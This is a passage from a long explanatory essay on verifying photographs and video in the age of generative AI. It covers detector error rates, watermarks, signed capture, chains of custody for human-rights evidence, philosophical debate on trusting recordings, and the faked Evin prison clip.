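NewsGuard also gives Hive a detection rate of 73.33 percent in the last category, but nine of 15 is 60 percent. The 73.33 percent figure matches the combined rate for all five tools, 55 of 75.

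AI or Not was 15 times as likely to flag a picture whose meaning had been changed as an untouched one, so its flag is strong evidence that AI altered the picture. But it also flagged 13 of the 15 pictures with only cosmetic changes, so a flag does little to show whether the picture's meaning was changed. Sightengine never flagged an untouched photograph, but it missed ten of the 15 falsified ones, so a clean result was only 1.5 times as likely on an untouched picture as on a falsified one. These samples are small, and even zero errors in 15 pictures is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 18 percent.

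Detectors seem to have improved on hybrids. GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year* describes a February 2024 test in which WITNESS researchers replaced a car with a tank in a real photograph of Ukrainian refugees, and a detector rated the result as not likely to be AI-generated. Two years later, the five tools together detected nearly three-quarters of comparable edits, though the tests used different tools and pictures.

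NewsGuard made its own fakes and started from clean copies, but investigators often receive files that have passed through several apps. Van Ess cites research in which detectors were 45 to 50 percent less accurate on real-world images than on laboratory ones. He also cites a drop from about 79 percent on generators from 2020 to 38 percent on those from 2024. On an even mix of real and fake, 38 percent would be worse than guessing, so the figure may count only the share of fakes caught.

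People without training are bad at telling real images from AI ones. Claes de Vreese, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, said in November 2026 that researchers there were surprised at how soon people had lost this ability. Many still believe they have it, he told EenVandaag for *Echt of nep?* (2026). Subject knowledge doesn't solve the problem, because peer reviewers can't reliably spot fake biomedical images, as Yesil (2026) reports in *Generative AI Forgeries Fool Experts and Automated Detectors*.

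Training can help, at least with faces. Yildirim reports in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (2026) that researchers at the Australian National University taught people to recognise AI-generated faces from six characteristics, and some reached "near-perfect accuracy". The result is encouraging for anyone checking a profile picture, but it is little evidence that people could learn to spot an altered badge on a real soldier. Later generators may also stop producing the six characteristics, as earlier ones stopped producing bad teeth.

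### Scores without reasons, and missing watermarks

At a workshop in June 2026, reporters complained that a 70 percent rating from a forensic tool didn't help them. They wanted a yes or no, and they couldn't explain the number to readers because the tools are often "black boxes", according to *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026).

They are right that the score comes without reasons, but replacing it with a yes or no would only hide the uncertainty. Even a well-calibrated score of 70 percent depends on the mix of real and fake images the developer used. If half of those images were fake, the score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 70 to 30, or about 2.3, and an investigator would still have to combine that ratio with how common fakes are among the pictures at hand. It would be more useful to know how often the tool errs on similar files and which part of the picture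 produced the score.

Watermarks give a clearer answer, but only when the detector finds one. In July 2026 a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread online, and an invisible watermark exposed it. His office then released a genuine photograph. Some tools found no trace of AI in the genuine photograph and others reported a low probability of AI, but none could prove it real (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026, *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*).

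OpenAI warns users that a result is inconclusive when its checker finds no signal, because someone may have stripped the signal out (*Advancing content provenance*). Another company's model may also have made the image (*Content provenance*). Suppose 30 percent of the fakes an investigator sees carry a readable watermark and no genuine pictures do. A genuine picture is then about 1.4 times as likely as a fake to lack a readable watermark (1 to 0.7).

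Finding a watermark doesn't prove the scene is false, either. Sharpening a real photograph with a generator may add one, and an opponent could do this on purpose to make the photograph look synthetic. Microsoft researchers examine such "reversal" attacks in *Media Integrity and Authentication*.

### The crowd photograph from Tehran

On 9 March 2026 *The New York Times* published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be Iran's new supreme leader. The same day, an X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute declared the picture "manufactured" and posted an error level analysis and a "normal map" as evidence. The thread drew more than 600,000 views, and screenshots of it spread among Iranians abroad, according to anlen and Alimardani (2026) in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*.

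The journalist Craig Silverman found that the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's interface still around the photograph. A screenshot is a new image with new compression, so error level analysis could no longer show the history of the original file. The test also highlights unedited sharp edges and busy textures, and a dense crowd has many of both.

The normal map was even less relevant to detecting forgery. Graphics artists use normal maps to simulate how light falls on a textured surface. On a flat photograph, the technique only turns differences between neighbouring pixels into colours. Silverman calls such displays "forensic cosplay". The *Times* replied that the analysis "misrepresents standard image compression behavior", but the claim had already taken hold in diaspora communities.

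In another case that month, the heatmaps used to discredit photographs of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran appear to have been fabricated. A second photographer's pictures of the same scene, taken seconds later from another position, supported the originals.

A genuine result from a working detector can do the same damage. After rumours that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died, he posted a video of himself in a café. Users circulated a result from the detector Hive that gave the video a score of 96.9 percent for AI, and some took it as proof of his death. Blachez and colleagues say other images of the café confirmed that the video was real, and that a filter or light edit had apparently triggered the score. In their own tests, Hive made no mistakes on the 15 untouched photographs.

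### Using a result as one piece of evidence

Giving up detectors would not stop this kind of abuse, since anyone can fabricate a heatmap without one. Forensic analysts can instead say how far a result can be trusted and which copy of the file they tested. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age*, published in August 2026 by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, treats tools as parts of a longer process in which several checks together build confidence. It separates tools that trace an item's origin from tools that help test whether the item shows what someone claims. The centre hasn't tested every tool it lists and doesn't endorse them. Van Ess gives users of Image Whisperer similar advice, calling it "a helper, not a judge".

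An investigator checking the badge photograph would ask for the original file and choose the badge as the region to test before running the software. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that someone altered the badge, and the test flags 60 percent of altered badges and 6 percent of untouched ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the odds of an edit from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71 percent. That is enough to justify holding the picture back and looking for another photograph of the same soldier, but not telling readers that it is a forgery, because on these figures nearly three in ten flagged badges would be genuine.

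## The case for securing recordings from the moment of capture

If the photograph of the soldier had come from a camera that signs its pictures, the altered file would fail an automatic check, and nobody would need to search for the altered badge. The signed original would still show the real one. Supporters of signed capture want genuine recordings to carry evidence of their origin, so that less depends on catching fakes.

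The idea of securing recordings at capture is older than today's generators. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), Gregory recounts that people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false about fifteen years ago. He and his colleagues at WITNESS worked with the Guardian Project, which develops privacy software, to build a capture app now called ProofMode. They also urged phone makers to put something similar in every camera, and spoke to Apple in about 2016. Apple announced its own version in September 2026.

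### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A hash is a number that a program calculates from every bit of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit number whatever the file's size. Changing a single pixel changes about half of those bits, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. If an investigator records a video's hash on Monday and calculates the same number in court years later, nobody has changed the file since Monday.

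A hash recorded at capture can reveal later changes to a video only if nobody can replace that hash, because someone who alters the video can hash the altered version just as easily. Comparing hashes also doesn't show whether a change was harmless or dishonest. When a messaging app recompresses a video, the copy looks the same but has a completely different hash.

A digital signature ties a hash to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. RSA, an older scheme, is simple enough to show with small numbers. Say the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The signer calculates

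signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone who has the public key can then calculate

16³ mod 33 = 4

The result equals the hash, so the file is intact and someone with the private key signed it. If a forger changes the file and its hash becomes 5, the check fails. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, because 33 is easy to split into 3 × 11, and anyone who does so can work out the private key.

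Checking a recording's digital signature identifies the key that signed it, which may be in a camera or held by a company or a thief. A certificate authority links the key to a maker or device by issuing a certificate, and can revoke the certificate if something goes wrong.

To get a trusted timestamp, a device sends the recording's hash to an outside service. The service adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together, without seeing the recording. This proves that the file existed by that time, though it may be much older. Such proof can become more useful over time. If an archive obtained a timestamp for a video in 2016, no generator released since then could have made it.

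Securing a recording at capture does not prove that the scene was real. A camera will sign a picture of actors lying in fake blood, or of a synthetic image displayed on a good monitor.

### Content Credentials and Apple's digital negative

The main standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group. Its Content Credentials are signed records of how a device or program made or edited a file. C2PA explains that each contains hashes of the file and the record, so changing either breaks the link between them. A photographer can still adjust the colours of a signed picture in compatible software, which adds the edit to the picture's history.

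Checkers need to know which signers to trust, so C2PA keeps a list of approved certificate authorities. Its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a conformance programme that covers those authorities and the products that create or read credentials. C2PA froze an earlier, interim list on 1 January 2026. Anything signed with a certificate on that list while the certificate was valid still passes under what C2PA calls the legacy trust model, so a picture can pass even if it came from a product that has not met the newer requirements.

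Apple (2026) argues that existing systems sign pictures too late. If a phone signs a picture only after its software has processed it, someone who has compromised the software can swap the picture before it is signed. In Apple's system, called Reference Image, the camera sensor signs the raw pixels before the operating system receives them. A separate security chip signs the few details that come from elsewhere in the phone, such as the digital zoom.

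The result is a "digital negative". If the photographer chooses to develop it, Apple's servers check the signatures, process the picture only enough to make it viewable, and sign the resulting reference image. The photographer can edit the normal version of the photo freely, but anything removed from it remains visible in the reference image.

Apple also sets an earliest and a latest possible time of capture. The phone collects a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and embeds the most recent one in the negative. That timestamp didn't exist until Apple issued it, so the sensor must have captured the picture afterwards. The phone requests a second timestamp after capture, which sets the later limit. Investigators bracket dates in much the same way, but their limits are often days apart. A phone with no connection between 10:00 and 18:00 could still take a reference image,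 but the limits might then be eight hours apart.

Every developed picture carries the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two pictures came from one phone. Gregory credits Apple with not tying trust in an image to the photographer's identity. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports developers' objection that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. The negative, however, is specific to one phone. After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and purges it 30 days later unless the owner recovers it, so an investigator who wants this earliest link in the chain of custody has to ask for it quickly.

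### Which devices can sign

Support for content credentials varies widely between phones. Google's Pixel 10 phones were the first to attach them to every photo from their camera app, according to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attached them only to pictures with AI edits, an approach that PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) calls "extremely misguided".

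Among makers of dedicated cameras, Canon began in May to offer news organisations a system that issues certificates and applies trusted timestamps (Canon, 2026). Sony opened its service to individual photographers on 2 December, as Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*.

| Maker | Signed capture in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, in a mode the user must turn on; Apple's own system |
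| Google | Pixel 10, for every photo from its camera app |
| Sony | Ten camera models, with a paid licence |
| Leica | Built into several cameras |
| Canon | EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, for news organisations |
| Nikon | No service since a security flaw in 2025 |
| Fujifilm and Panasonic | Both back C2PA but have released nothing |

Most of these devices are expensive, and several of the services cover only still pictures. Sony charges individuals $24.99 a year to sign stills and offers video verification only to news organisations. Much of the footage investigators have to check comes from ordinary phones.

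### From phone to courtroom

Human rights groups worked on securing footage from ordinary phones long before most camera makers did. In 2015 the International Bar Association launched the app eyeWitness to Atrocities. Suppose a nurse uses such an app to film a shelled clinic at 14:05. The app calculates the video's hash and stores it with the time, the phone's location and the mobile masts and Wi-Fi networks in range. It keeps the video in encrypted storage, apart from her ordinary photos.

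At 19:40 she finds a connection and sends the video to the project's server. The server logs the time of arrival and recalculates the hash to confirm that nothing changed on the way. She can then delete the video from her phone before she reaches a checkpoint.

The project's staff leave the original untouched, and the system logs everyone who opens it. An analyst works on a copy, noting the software she uses, any section she brightens or slows down, and the hash of each new file. When a prosecutor requests the video a year later, the log records who sent it, who received it and when, and the recipient recalculates the hash.

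In court, a member of staff explains the system and vouches for the log. The defence can compute the exhibit's hash for itself. If it matches the original hash, the judges are watching the same file that the app sealed in the nurse's phone. The court's rules of evidence determine whether they may consider it.

The log can still contain false information from the start. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, warns that someone could feed a camera fake GPS signals. The list of masts and networks makes this harder, because the forger would have to fake those too.

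Courts have already used recordings secured at capture. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity, and the evidence included photographs taken with the eyeWitness app.

Most witnesses have no such app. They post a video on Telegram or Facebook, and the documented chain of custody begins only when someone saves the post. In 2020, the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office published standards for this work in the Berkeley Protocol. Under the protocol, investigators should keep the web address, the page's source code, an image of the full page, the media file with its metadata, and context such as comments. They should also record who collected the material, when and from which internet address, and calculate a hash.

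Mnemonic, a Berlin organisation that grew out of the Syrian Archive, saves copies of posts from conflicts in Syria, Yemen, Sudan, Ukraine and elsewhere. Speed matters because platforms delete violent material, as YouTube did with many Syrian videos in 2017. A saved copy also gives investigators a fixed version to work from if the uploader edits or replaces the post.

An archive can't document what happened to a file before it arrived, though. If Mnemonic saves a video three days after the attack and someone altered it on the second day, every later hash will match the altered version. Forgers of provenance papers have exploited a similar gap, since careful records of an object's later owners don't prove where it came from.

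### Valid signatures on false pictures

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators whose images need to be highly trustworthy. Eight days later the company confirmed a flaw that had let the photographer Adam Horshack get the camera to validate an image from another camera that had no certificate. He later made it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

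Nikon suspended the service, but cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud. The company then revoked every certificate it had issued. The available verification tools still accepted Horshack's fakes because they did not check for revoked certificates by default. When he forced a tool to check, the fakes failed. He asked the developers of one tool to make that check the default.

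The cryptography worked throughout. The pug picture had a valid signature from a real Nikon camera, but the camera had signed an image its sensor never captured.

Timestamps could not preserve trust in the genuine pictures either. C2PA allows revocation by time, so if a thief steals a signing key in June, checkers can still trust signatures timestamped in May. But Nikon's flaw was there from the launch, so no date separated safe signatures from doubtful ones. Everyone who had used the service lost their proof of provenance, and Stout reports that Nikon had still not restored it in December 2026.

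Suppose that 20 percent of genuine pictures and 0.1 percent of fakes carry a valid signature. A valid signature is then 200 times as likely on a genuine picture as on a fake. If a flaw becomes widely known and 5 percent of fakes carry one, this likelihood ratio falls to 4. These invented figures show why checkers need to know which devices have unrepaired flaws. In August 2026 Buchanan, in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, presented an AI-generated image that passed as an unedited photograph from a Pixel phone, whose camera app has C2PA's highest security rating.

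A forger who can't break into a camera can point it at a screen. Sony's cameras record depth information at the moment of exposure, which can show whether the subject was three-dimensional or flat, though in some conditions the result is inconclusive. Apple runs an AI model on the raw data to check that it has the physical characteristics of an Apple sensor, and it can revoke all the images from a suspicious sensor. But a photograph of a screen also comes from a real sensor. Gregory notes that Apple's design paper doesn't specify whether the model also checks for screens, as specialist capture apps have done for some time.

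Depth information does not help detect a staged scene, because the actors are three-dimensional too. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tells customers that the service doesn't verify whether claims about what a photo shows are true.

### Credentials that disappear on the way

Many viewers never see a recording's credentials. These are usually stored in the file's metadata, so they are lost when a platform strips it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. The test used a fake, but a platform that discards a fake's credentials is likely to discard a genuine recording's too.

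Some companies now preserve a recording's credentials. Cloudflare, whose network handles about a fifth of the web, can keep them intact when it resizes an image, but only if the site's owner chooses this, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*, a post on a software company's blog. C2PA also allows a watermark to link a copy that has lost its credentials to a record stored elsewhere. An investigator's simplest option is still to ask the uploader for the original file.

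Often the original has no credentials either. Few devices can add them, so nearly all bystander footage from war zones probably lacks them.

### When the algorithms age

Signatures also depend on sound mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public. They said the findings do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. The statement doesn't mention signed media and is not evidence that anyone can forge the signatures of a particular camera or of C2PA.

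Still, evidence may have to last decades before a war crimes trial. If a signature scheme fails in that time, a forger could work out an old private key and sign new fakes with it. An archive can protect its holdings by renewing the proof while the old scheme is still secure. It hashes the recording together with its existing signature and timestamp, then obtains a new timestamp under a stronger scheme. This proves the old signature existed before anyone could have forged it. Gregory says Apple designed the signature on its reference images to stay secure for decades, but much older material will need renewal.

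Hash methods can fail too, though not always completely. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an algorithm still in wide use. They had to prepare both files together, so a forger couldn't use their method to make a fake that matched a video someone else had already hashed. Many old SHA-1 records therefore remained useful.

### Recordings without a signature

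If people come to expect signatures, they may distrust recordings without them. The ACLU asks whether viewers will dismiss a video of abuses by the authorities because the person who filmed it couldn't afford the latest device. The World Privacy Forum notes that missing C2PA data can itself lower trust in a picture. It adds that C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes people losing control of their personal information and the suppression of speech.

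One reply is that a missing signature means little while few people can sign, but this becomes less true as signing spreads. In the example above, 80 percent of genuine pictures and 99.9 percent of fakes have no signature, so the likelihood ratio for a missing signature is about 0.8. An investigator who started at even odds would still put the chance that an unsigned picture is genuine at 44 percent. If 90 percent of genuine pictures carried a signature, the ratio would fall to about 0.1 and the investigator's estimate to 9 percent.

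That figure would be wrong for a witness whose phone can't sign recordings. Her video would have no signature whether it was genuine or fake, so the missing signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. Apps such as ProofMode can help by adding signed capture to ordinary phones, but a witness has to install one before the event she records, and having it could endanger her if soldiers search her phone.

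A forger can claim that a recording has no signature because it was made on an old phone. Before an investigator treats a missing signature as neutral, someone has to establish which device the witness used by examining the original file, checking her earlier posts or asking people who know her.

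## The case for relying on witnesses and institutions

An investigator who asks a witness's neighbours what phone she owns is relying on their word, not on anything in the file. Some people think verification always depends on someone's word, so a recording is only as trustworthy as the people who vouch for it, such as the woman who filmed it, the reporter who found her and the newsroom that published the result.

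Two philosophers disagree about how far we can rely on witnesses and institutions once anyone can fabricate a video. Regina Rini thinks recordings are a large part of what keeps people truthful, so if we stopped trusting recordings, we would also trust people less. Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks that trusting a recording has always meant trusting people.

### Why speakers are careful when someone may be filming

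*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) starts from testimony, which is what we learn because someone tells us. A person who testifies implies that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about. People who often mislead others get a reputation as liars or fools, and fear of this gives even dishonest people a reason to be accurate.

Rini argues that recordings strengthen this reason in two ways. The first, which she calls acute correction, is by exposing a particular false statement. For example, Richard Nixon denied for months in 1974 that he had known of the Watergate cover-up. He then had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks.

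The other way, passive regulation, works even when no tape exists. People who describe a public event know that someone may have filmed it, so they describe it more carefully. After President Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he had "tapes" of their conversations, then admitted that he had none. Many observers trusted Comey more afterward because he had given his account knowing that a tape might exist. Rini considers passive regulation more important than the dramatic corrections.

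Suppose an official is deciding whether to lie about a shooting. He would gain 3 units of whatever he values by lying and lose 10 if exposed. If there is a 50 percent chance that someone filmed the shooting, and everyone would believe the video, his expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he is better off not lying. If there is only a 50 percent chance that people would believe the video, his expected loss falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, which is less than he would gain by lying. This can happen even if nobody makes a deepfake, as long as people know that someone could.

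Rini also argues that a recording can overrule a person's word because it isn't itself anyone's word. An 1865 photograph of Looty, Queen Victoria's Pekingese, gives the viewer something closer to seeing the dog than an 1861 painting does, since the painting's accuracy depends on the painter's skill and honesty. Rini expects "backstop crises", public fights over whether some important recording is genuine, to turn videos into something like paintings, "only as reliable as the reputation of their creator". A video would then be one more piece of testimony and couldn't settle a dispute between other people.

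She anticipates the objection that people kept trusting photographs after Photoshop. She replies that video has been supporting photographs too, since people who doubt a picture ask to see the footage, and that nobody could produce a fake video quickly enough to meet that challenge. In 2016 a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign answered that no camera had captured it, and journalists then found two videos from different angles. A campaign could dismiss both as fake once people know how easily videos can be fabricated.

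### Habgood-Coote's reply

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that learning from a video has always meant relying on other people. He compares recordings to instruments such as thermometers. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, even if she couldn't name any of them. Similarly, a viewer of news footage depends on a profession that punishes photographers who fake pictures.

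Even an unaltered photograph depends on the people who make the film and print the picture. Until the 1980s, manufacturers and printers calibrated colour film for white skin, so dark-skinned people's faces often disappeared into shadows that were not in the original scene.

On this account, deceptive deepfakes break norms that people were already breaking, and they make video less reliable without turning it into a different kind of evidence. Don Fallis, another philosopher, also sees the damage as a matter of degree. He thinks deepfakes reduce the amount of information a video carries.

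Habgood-Coote's history of photography supports this. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later Eugène Appert sold pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune that he had made by posing actors and pasting Communards' heads onto them. Some supposed film of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898 showed toy boats. The editor of a photography magazine wrote that year that "everybody 'fakes'".

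News photography later became much more trustworthy, and Habgood-Coote, following the historian Andie Tucher, credits a change in the profession. Reporters had begun to define themselves by their commitment to facts and to use "fake" as an insult, and news photographers did the same. Habgood-Coote thinks similar pressure could work on deepfakes. He adds that anyone who says deepfakes make video worthless has to explain why the earlier fakery didn't make photographs worthless.

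### Where the two arguments collide

Habgood-Coote is probably right that viewers always depended on other people, but this weakens Rini's argument less than it seems to. A thermometer can expose a shopkeeper's lie about his freezer's temperature, even though strangers built the thermometer, because those strangers have no stake in the lie. A bystander's video can expose an official's lie for the same reason. Rini's argument requires only a source separate from the speaker, and it makes little difference whether philosophers call that source perception or a social practice.

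But if separation is what matters, one person's word can also check another's. Habgood-Coote suggests in a footnote that people may already test different sources of testimony against one another, in which case it would be no disaster if video became testimony too. Suppose other witnesses would expose the official's lie one time in five, whether or not a video did. His chance of exposure is then 1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, and his expected loss is 4, which again exceeds what he gains by lying. Witnesses can make up for video's lost value as evidence, provided that enough of them saw the event and the public would believe them.

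The history gives weaker support for optimism. Professional pressure worked on photographers who had colleagues, employers and a reputation to protect, and an anonymous account has none of these. Habgood-Coote does have an online example, the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, which Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started in 2014 and which people used to call out fake Twitter accounts posing as Black users. But he also relied on the poor quality of deepfakes at the time, most of which he called "superbly janky", and on the skill it took to make a good one. That part of his case no longer holds, because video generators have become much better and easier to use.

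Rini warned in 2020 that within a few years we might have little reason to trust the testimony of strangers, and the evidence since then has been mixed too. In Minneapolis in 2026, officials gave a false account of Alex Pretti's death even though several bystanders had filmed it, so the risk of exposure did not keep them accurate. This isn't clear evidence for her theory, because officials also lied when people trusted video more. Acute correction still worked, since the bystanders' footage contradicted the officials.

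### Going back to the people who were there

Some visual investigators now work more closely with witnesses. Robert Trafford told Columbia Journalism Review that Forensic Architecture uses "a lot more witness interviewing" as part of what he calls collaborative reconstruction. The agency still checks these accounts with the usual open-source methods. For example, if a witness says she was in her kitchen when she heard a blast, investigators can check what she could have seen from the window.

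Imogen Piper, a visual forensics reporter at *The Washington Post*, works with reporters in the field who can corroborate what she finds. She worries less about proving that a picture is synthetic than about convincing people that a real one is real.

A witness can help verify a recording if she knows about the recording and not just the event. For the disputed Borhan Street video, a reporter in Tehran could find the CCTV camera, check whether it covers the view in the clip, and ask its owner for the original recording. She could also look for whoever filmed the screen.

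Someone who was present can also describe what happened before the clip began or outside the frame. James Harkin, who directs the Centre for Investigative Journalism, argues that half-truths are a bigger problem for journalism than faked images. A genuine clip of a fight that starts after the first blow would pass every test of the file's authenticity, even though it doesn't show who struck first.

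The WITNESS researchers, writing for the Reuters Institute, want people who know the local language, society and politics to lead investigations. They think these investigators spot implausible details and judge sources better than analysts who work remotely. In one test, they altered a photograph of a rescue after the 2024 floods in Spain by adding an Arabic street sign, putting some people in military clothing and removing the words "Guardia Civil" from a rescuer's jacket. Gemini confidently placed the scene in Morocco after the September 2023 earthquake.

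WITNESS's case for local knowledge is plausible, though it rests mainly on the organisation's experience. Someone from the flooded town might have recognised the street at once, but the test exposed a weakness in a chatbot, and WITNESS did not compare local investigators with remote ones. WITNESS also warns that open-source investigation is becoming a profession centred on wealthy institutions, which may value tools and credentials above the judgement of people who live where the footage was shot.

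### Mistakes, lies and closed borders

Witnesses make honest mistakes. Thousands of people were present when John F. Kennedy was shot in 1963, and they disagreed about where the shots came from. Abraham Zapruder's film of the motorcade helped investigators sort through their accounts. The journalist Max Holland, whom Rini cites, later argued that the film also misled them. In his theory, the first shot came before Zapruder started his camera, and the official inquiry wrongly tried to fit all three shots into the footage.

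Witnesses also lie, and sincere people vouch for them. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, endorsed photographs of fairies taken by two girls in Yorkshire. Kodak's technicians saw no signs of fakery in the negatives but refused to certify them. The girls had posed cardboard drawings, as they admitted some sixty years later. Conan Doyle had considered that possibility but ruled it out, partly because one girl had a "frank nature" and partly because she drew fairies badly when his investigator tested her. Her good character was weak evidence of what had stood in front of the camera. A court can put a witness under oath and have the other side cross-examine her, but a journalist can usually do neither.

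Institutions also make mistakes, as newsrooms did with the fabricated Evin prison video and Iran's fourth missile. A news organisation can at least correct itself under its own name, as the Associated Press did when it withdrew the Princess of Wales's photograph. Habgood-Coote, though, thinks much of the public's distrust of established outlets is justified, and he objects to proposals that defend these institutions without reforming them.

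Relying on reputation also favours people who are already trusted. Rini points out that before recordings existed, marginalised people were especially likely to be disbelieved, and that phone videos of police violence against them helped Black Americans confront a sceptical public. If such a video counts for no more than the word of the person who filmed it, a bystander's account again has to compete with a police spokesman's.

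Reporters often can't get to the scene. Visual investigation became prominent during the Syrian war because reporting in person had become too dangerous. Malachy Browne of *The New York Times* still thinks it is most useful in places reporters can't reach, such as Sudan, Gaza, Iran and parts of Ukraine. IMI's *67 journalists killed over their reporting globally in 2025* (2025) cites a toll compiled by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) for the year to 1 December 2025. RSF attributes 43 percent of the deaths, or about 29, to Israeli forces in Gaza. Field reporting is therefore hardest in some of the places where it is most needed to check disputed footage.

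### When the trusted person is the fake

Forgers can also copy the faces and voices of people audiences trust. Between December 2023 and December 2025, RSF identified at least 100 journalists in 27 countries who had been targeted by deepfakes, according to its *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)* (July 2026).

The figure counts the cases RSF found, and the group has not described a systematic sampling method. RSF calls the documented cases only the visible part of a much larger problem, and wrote in its announcement that it identified the victims "though not exhaustively" (quoted in Ground News' *Analysis of 100 Deepfakes*). The count is therefore a minimum, and it can't show what share of journalists are targeted by deepfakes or whether the problem is worse in one country than another, since RSF may hear about more cases in some places. The same caution applies to the finding that women were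 the targets in 74 percent of cases, a figure given in an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Journalists, Especially Women, Worldwide* (2026).

RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)* describes three uses of these fakes. The most common is fraud, in which a familiar presenter appears to sell a supplement or an investment, and one journalist may face hundreds of such posts at once. Others spread political falsehoods. In September 2025, a fake video showed the Portuguese presenter Pedro Benevides claiming that his government had conspired with drug companies during the pandemic. The rest, including pornographic fakes of women journalists, are meant to humiliate and silence their targets, and can do so even if no viewer is fooled. If they drive a reporter out of her job, she can no longer vouch for recordings as a journalist.

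Whole news organisations face the same problem. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) recounts that NewsGuard counted at least 906 fake reports under the names of 163 real outlets in 21 countries between March 2023 and September 2026. NewsGuard attributes them to three Kremlin-linked campaigns. The forgers used Euronews's name most often, 82 times, and some fakes included a reporter's cloned voice.

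A generator can produce a newsroom's logo or a familiar face. Neither is evidence that the newsroom backs a clip unless the newsroom confirms it through a channel the forger doesn't control, such as its own website or a telephone number the investigator already had. RSF advises media organisations to mark everything they publish with authenticating metadata or invisible watermarks.

Interviews with witnesses need the same care. In 2020 Rini imagined a politician's staff claiming that a damaging video interview had featured an actor using a live deepfake. An investigator who interviews a stranger in a war zone by video call now has to take that possibility seriously. A local colleague who visits the witness can confirm that she exists and lives where she says. If the colleague also asks the neighbours about the video, he should find out why each believes it is real, since some may only have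 watched the same clip online.

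## What corroboration proves, and when sources are independent

Neighbours who believe a video only because they watched it online provide no further evidence that it is real, however many there are. A video's match with a known place, time and event can be equally weak evidence, since a forger can copy all three from a photograph and the news. Two videos of Israeli strikes on Tehran in June 2025 show how much such matches can prove.

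### The gate at Evin prison

On 23 June 2025, the day before Israel and Iran agreed to a ceasefire, Israeli forces bombed Evin, a prison in northern Tehran known for holding dissidents. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025) puts the strikes between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. They hit buildings hundreds of metres apart and destroyed the main entrance. Iranian officials said the strikes killed at least 80 people, including prisoners, staff and visiting relatives.

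Before the bombing ended, a six-second black-and-white clip appeared on X. It looked like security camera footage of the prison entrance, which explodes just before the two-second mark. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared it with the words "Viva la libertad, carajo!" (roughly, "Long live freedom, damn it!"). According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), outlets including *The New York Times*, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD showed or cited the clip and later removed it. The *Times* said the clip "appears to have been digitally manipulated".

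The newsrooms had reasons to believe the video. It showed the real gate, as anyone could confirm on Google Street View. The attack was real, Israel had confirmed it, and a senior minister had posted the video. Poor picture quality is also normal for a security camera.

Taouk and Hair (2025) reported for the Australian broadcaster ABC that Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, said the video's quality was also too poor for his company's detection models. His team at the company, GetReal, instead found a photograph of the entrance in a 2023 news article that matched the video's first frame. DW compared the two and found the same tiles missing to the left of the gate and the same bare shrubs in the corner. But photographs of the damage taken that week, in late June, show the trees and bushes in full leaf.

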